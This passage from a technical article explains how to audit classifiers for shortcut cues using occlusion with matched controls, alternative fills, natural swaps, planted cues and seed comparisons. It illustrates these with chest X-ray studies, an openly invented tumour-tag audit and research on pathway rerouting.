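### Matched controls

Next, the auditor applies the same fill to control areas of the same size and shape, as Basu and Chakraborty did with random sets of words. The excess is the drop at the suspected cue minus the average drop at the controls.

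The position of the controls affects the result. In 452 X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues put a black rectangle over the region a radiologist had marked as showing the disease. As controls, they put a rectangle of the same size in a far corner and, separately, at an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

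| System | Marked region | Corner | Matched position | Excess over corner | Excess over matched position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

(Some excesses differ slightly from a plain subtraction because of rounding and unanswered questions.)

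For Qwen, moving the control out of the corner removed almost half of the excess. The corner of an X-ray is often dark and empty, so a black rectangle there changes little and makes a weak control. A rectangle at the matched position can have the opposite problem and change too much. Fluid in the lungs usually affects both sides, and for that condition the matched rectangles changed 33–58% of the three vision-language systems' correct answers. Some of those rectangles probably covered real signs of disease, in which case subtracting their effect understates reliance. Reporting the results with both controls gives a range of estimates for reliance.

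The size of the mask also matters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for models that analyze tissue images, advises testing several sizes because a large mask can remove several features at once and a small one can give unstable scores.

### Other fills and natural changes

A reaction specific to black patches should shrink when the auditor switches to another fill. The pathology recommendations prefer blur or generated tissue to solid colours, which create textures that no tissue has. They also advise checking that the method highlights the same regions across hospitals and scanners. A region that stands out at only one hospital is suspect, but consistent results don't rule out shortcuts, because some exist at every hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts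 over signal*, found that the patient's position in the picture differed between COVID-19 and other X-rays in both of their datasets.

The fourth check replaces the cue with a different natural value instead of an artificial fill. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, whose style differed between the sources of positive and negative images. Gradient-based attributions had highlighted these letters in networks trained to detect COVID-19. When the researchers swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (a drop of 5.63 in log-odds) and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one (a rise of 13.85).

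As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, no random patch lowered the first score as much as the marker did, and four raised the second score more than the marker did. This is strong evidence for that pair of images, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on a typical X-ray.

Natural changes need controls as well. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the whole X-ray with another patient's. In the four systems that used the image, 48–60% of correct answers changed when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but 18–26% changed even when it had the same label. In another system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so the changes in its answers had little to do with the disease.

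An auditor who swaps one cue can also miss a model's reliance on a broader property that the cue helps to reveal. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. The side markers were particularly influential, but when the researchers divided images from one system into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty. A disease detector that uses the hospital system as a cue could therefore give the same answer after an auditor swaps the marker, just as the two-dog classifier did when one dog was covered.

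### Planted cues and new seeds

If the first four checks find nothing, the auditor needs a positive control to test whether they could have found something. The auditor trains a copy of the model with a planted cue, confirms that the copy uses it, and runs the same audit on the copy. If the audit misses the cue, a clean result for the real model means little. If the audit finds it, the audit can detect cues of about that size and strength, so planting several cues that vary in both is worthwhile.

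Earlier experiments with planted cues also produced false alarms, so the auditor should include copies of the model trained without the cue. Even if the method raises no false alarms on 20 such copies, its false-alarm rate could still be 14%, because a method with that rate would pass all 20 about one time in 20.

As a last check, an auditor can repeat the audit on copies of the model trained with different random seeds. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task and, among the equally accurate ones, measured how closely each copy's word scores correlated with the average of the others. When the names "John" and "James" marked the two classes, the correlation was almost perfect. When they replaced "James" with random words, that class no longer had a word of its own to highlight,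 and its correlation fell to about 0.7.

Loncour and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network without altering the input. Scores can therefore vary between seeds even when the model has no fill to react to. Patterns across a whole dataset may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* reports that its correlations between regional importance scores were stable across seeds, although individual attribution maps can vary.

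Comparing fills with natural changes helps an auditor interpret the variation between seeds. If the effects of black fill and of a natural swap both vary, the copies probably rely on the cue to different degrees. If only the effect of black fill varies, they probably differ in how they react to black. In either case, the auditor still needs to test the deployed model itself.

### An invented audit

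Suppose an auditor suspects that a tumour detector relies on the hospital's tag, a small printed label on the scan. This audit and its figures are invented. The auditor takes one scan and separately blacks out the tag, blurs it, and swaps it for another, recording how far the tumour score falls each time. The controls for the black fill and blur are the same edits made to equal areas elsewhere on the scan. The controls for the swap are equally small natural edits, such as changing a digit in the date.

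| Edit | Drop at the tag | Average drop at controls | Standard deviation of controls | Excess | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Blur | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Another hospital's tag | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

The last column uses the spread of individual control areas because the tag is also a single area. Dividing by the standard error of the control average would be a mistake, because that error measures how precisely the average is known, not how much individual areas vary. With 100 controls, it would be 0.05 / √100 = 0.005 for black fill, and the excess of 0.08 would be 16 standard errors even if the tag were not unusual.

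The drop from the black fill is weak evidence of reliance by itself. Blacking out the tag causes a drop of 0.30, but blacking out an ordinary area of the same size causes a drop of 0.22. If the control drops follow a bell curve, about one control area in 18 would cause a drop at least as large as the tag's. An auditor who reported the whole 0.30 as reliance would be reporting almost four times the 0.08 excess over the control.

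The other two edits are stronger evidence, especially the swap, because it leaves the scan looking almost natural and similar edits elsewhere hardly changed the score. Together, the results support the claim that the model's score for this scan depends on the tag, by roughly 0.1. They don't show that the tag matters more than the tumour, or that the same holds for other scans. The auditor also can't treat the three probabilities as independent and multiply them, because all three tests concern the same tag on the same scan.

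This reasoning assumes that the auditor chose the tag before looking at any scores. If the auditor had instead covered each of 196 patches in turn and tested the one with the largest drop, an excess of 3 standard deviations would be unremarkable. Even if the drops differed only by chance, the largest would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Statisticians call using the same data to choose a question and to answer it "double dipping", as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains. The simplest remedy is to choose the region using some scans and test it on others. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) offers another, a p-value that accounts for the use of the model's own scores to select the region.

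### Why the subtraction is approximate

If the effects simply add up, the excess has three parts:

excess = effect of losing the tag + (reaction at the tag − reaction at the controls) − effect of losing what the controls covered

The excess equals the effect of losing the tag only if the model reacts equally to the fill over the tag and over the controls, and the controls cover nothing that matters. The blur result in the invented audit may not meet the first condition. Blurring barely changes smooth tissue but changes crisp letters a great deal, so the excess may partly reflect a bigger change to the image. Controls on other sharp-edged details would be fairer.

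The two effects together may also lower the score by more or less than the sum of their separate drops. Suppose a model gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.90, and that losing the tag and reacting to a black patch each lower the log-odds by 1. Covering a control area causes only the reaction and lowers the probability to 0.77, a drop of 0.13. Covering the tag causes both effects and lowers the probability to 0.55, a drop of 0.35. Subtracting the control drop leaves 0.22, but losing the tag without any reaction would lower the probability by only 0.13. In log-odds, the same subtraction gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is the correct effect of losing the tag. Auditors should therefore use log-odds where they can get them.

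Log-odds don't help if the patch changes how the model uses the tag. A black patch anywhere on the scan might make the rest harder to interpret, so that the detector relies more on the tag. Or any black patch might push the detector's answer to "healthy", making the excess zero however much the model normally relies on the tag. An auditor can test for this by swapping the tag twice, once on the clean scan and once with a black patch over a control area. If the swap has a different effect the second time, the effects of the patch and the tag interact, and the swap's effect on the clean scan is the better guide to reliance.

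Agreement between fills is evidence of reliance because black, blur and a different tag alter the scan in different ways, and a model is unlikely to react equally to all three. But all three change the same printed letters, so a model that is sensitive to any disturbance of text could produce similar excesses without having learned to associate the tag with tumours. Agreement can also come from a shared artefact, as seems to happen with the insertion rankings in *Back to the Baseline*.

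The close match between the excesses in the invented audit is partly luck. The black fill compares the tag with no tag, while the swap compares it with another hospital's tag. The two effects should be equal only if the model treats the other hospital's tag like no tag.

### Checking the computation inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether the model processes a masked input through the same computation as the clean one. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied cases where the computation differs, which they call pathway rerouting. In these cases, a masked picture gets a high score for the right class through feature detectors that contributed little to the original answer.

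One search is designed to provoke a reaction to unnatural inputs by directly optimising the insertion test. It replaces a set share of the picture, with several shares tested from 10% to 90%, and adjusts which pixels to replace to maximise the original class's score. A constrained version blocks any step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the clean picture.

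A later version of the paper adds a test of whether the masked pictures depend on the same detectors as the clean one. Near the end of the network, the researchers switch off channels, each of which detects some feature. They always choose the channel whose loss lowers the clean picture's score most, and stop when the score has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels off and calculate

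ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the network intact

A low ρ means that the model's answers on the masked pictures depended on the channels that supported its answers on the clean ones. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet pictures and two convolutional networks.

| Attribution | Insertion score, VGG16 | Insertion score, ResNet-50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
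| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Constrained search | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |
| Unconstrained search | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |

The unconstrained search had the best insertion scores of the methods tested, but it kept about 80% of its score when the channels were switched off. The clean picture loses at least half of its score by design, so the values for RISE are about what we would expect if its masked pictures used the same channels. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

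In a second test, the search started from an entirely black picture and looked for masks that made the network predict each of the 999 classes other than its original prediction. The unconstrained search succeeded for 93–100% of these classes, depending on the network, while the constrained search succeeded for about 0.1%. A black picture contains no evidence for any of these classes, so the pattern of the mask must have produced the predictions.

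The results show that a high insertion score can occur even when the model's computation is quite unlike the original one. They don't show how often ordinary occlusion causes rerouting, because ordinary occlusion doesn't involve searching through millions of patterns to place a grey square. The low ρ for RISE, which uses random masks, is mildly reassuring on this point.

The measure also has weaknesses. Zhang and Mcmillan acknowledge that ρ can rank methods but has no threshold at which an explanation becomes wrong. They also acknowledge that setting channels to zero can itself create unnatural internal states. When they used average values instead of zero, some ratios rose above 1. On a vision transformer, the unconstrained search scored 0.453 in a version of the test that masks tokens, slightly better than two established attribution methods.

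A high ρ can also arise without much rerouting. Suppose the clean picture's log-odds are 2 and the chosen channels contribute 3, so removing them lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. An optimised masked picture might have log-odds of 10, with 5 from the same channels. Removing them still leaves a probability of 0.99, so ρ is close to 1 even though half of the masked picture's evidence came from the original channels. An auditor would detect such cases by calculating the ratio from log-odds as well as probabilities.

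For the hospital tag, an auditor could compare the channels that change when the tag is blacked out with those that change when another hospital's tag replaces it. The auditor could then restore the channels that changed under the replacement to their clean values in the blacked-out scan, and measure how much of the drop passes through them. This is a form of activation patching, which Zhang and Mcmillan didn't test, and it also combines internal states that may never occur together naturally.

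### What an audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its items include the exact output explained, the division of the input into features, the fill, the number of samples and seeds, and the known failure modes. They consider dependence on the fill a failure only if researchers fail to state the fill or if they present the result as the one correct attribution.

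That is right about what a score means, but a reader who knows the fill still can't tell how much of the drop is reaction. Two other items on the checklist don't settle this either. One is a sanity check that replaces the model's weights with random numbers and confirms that the attribution changes. An attribution dominated by reaction can pass this check, because a learned reaction to black patches would also disappear with the learned weights. The other is a faithfulness score, such as the insertion score of 0.74 in one of their examples. The unconstrained search shows that a high insertion score can come from rerouting.

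A report on an occlusion audit should therefore also include:

- **The question.** "Does this model use the tag?", "Do its present decisions differ between hospitals?" and "Will it fail where there are no tags?" need different tests, so the report should say which one the audit addresses.
- **The fills.** The report should give each fill's value after preprocessing, since the meaning of zero varies. It should include the output for the fully masked input and the results for every fill tried, not only the one with the clearest effect.
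- **The controls.** Readers need the number of control areas, their positions, what they have in common with the cue, and the spread of their drops as well as the average.
- **The choice of region.** The auditor should state whether the suspicion came before the scores, and if not, whether the test used separate data.
- **The power to detect a cue.** A claim that the audit found no shortcut should come with the sizes and strengths of planted cues that the same procedure found and missed.

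In the invented audit, the auditor could report that swapping the tag lowered this scan's tumour score by 0.10, compared with 0.01 for similar edits, and that black fill gave a much less certain result. Because the auditor changed only the tag, the report would have to leave open whether the model also recognises the hospital by other signs.
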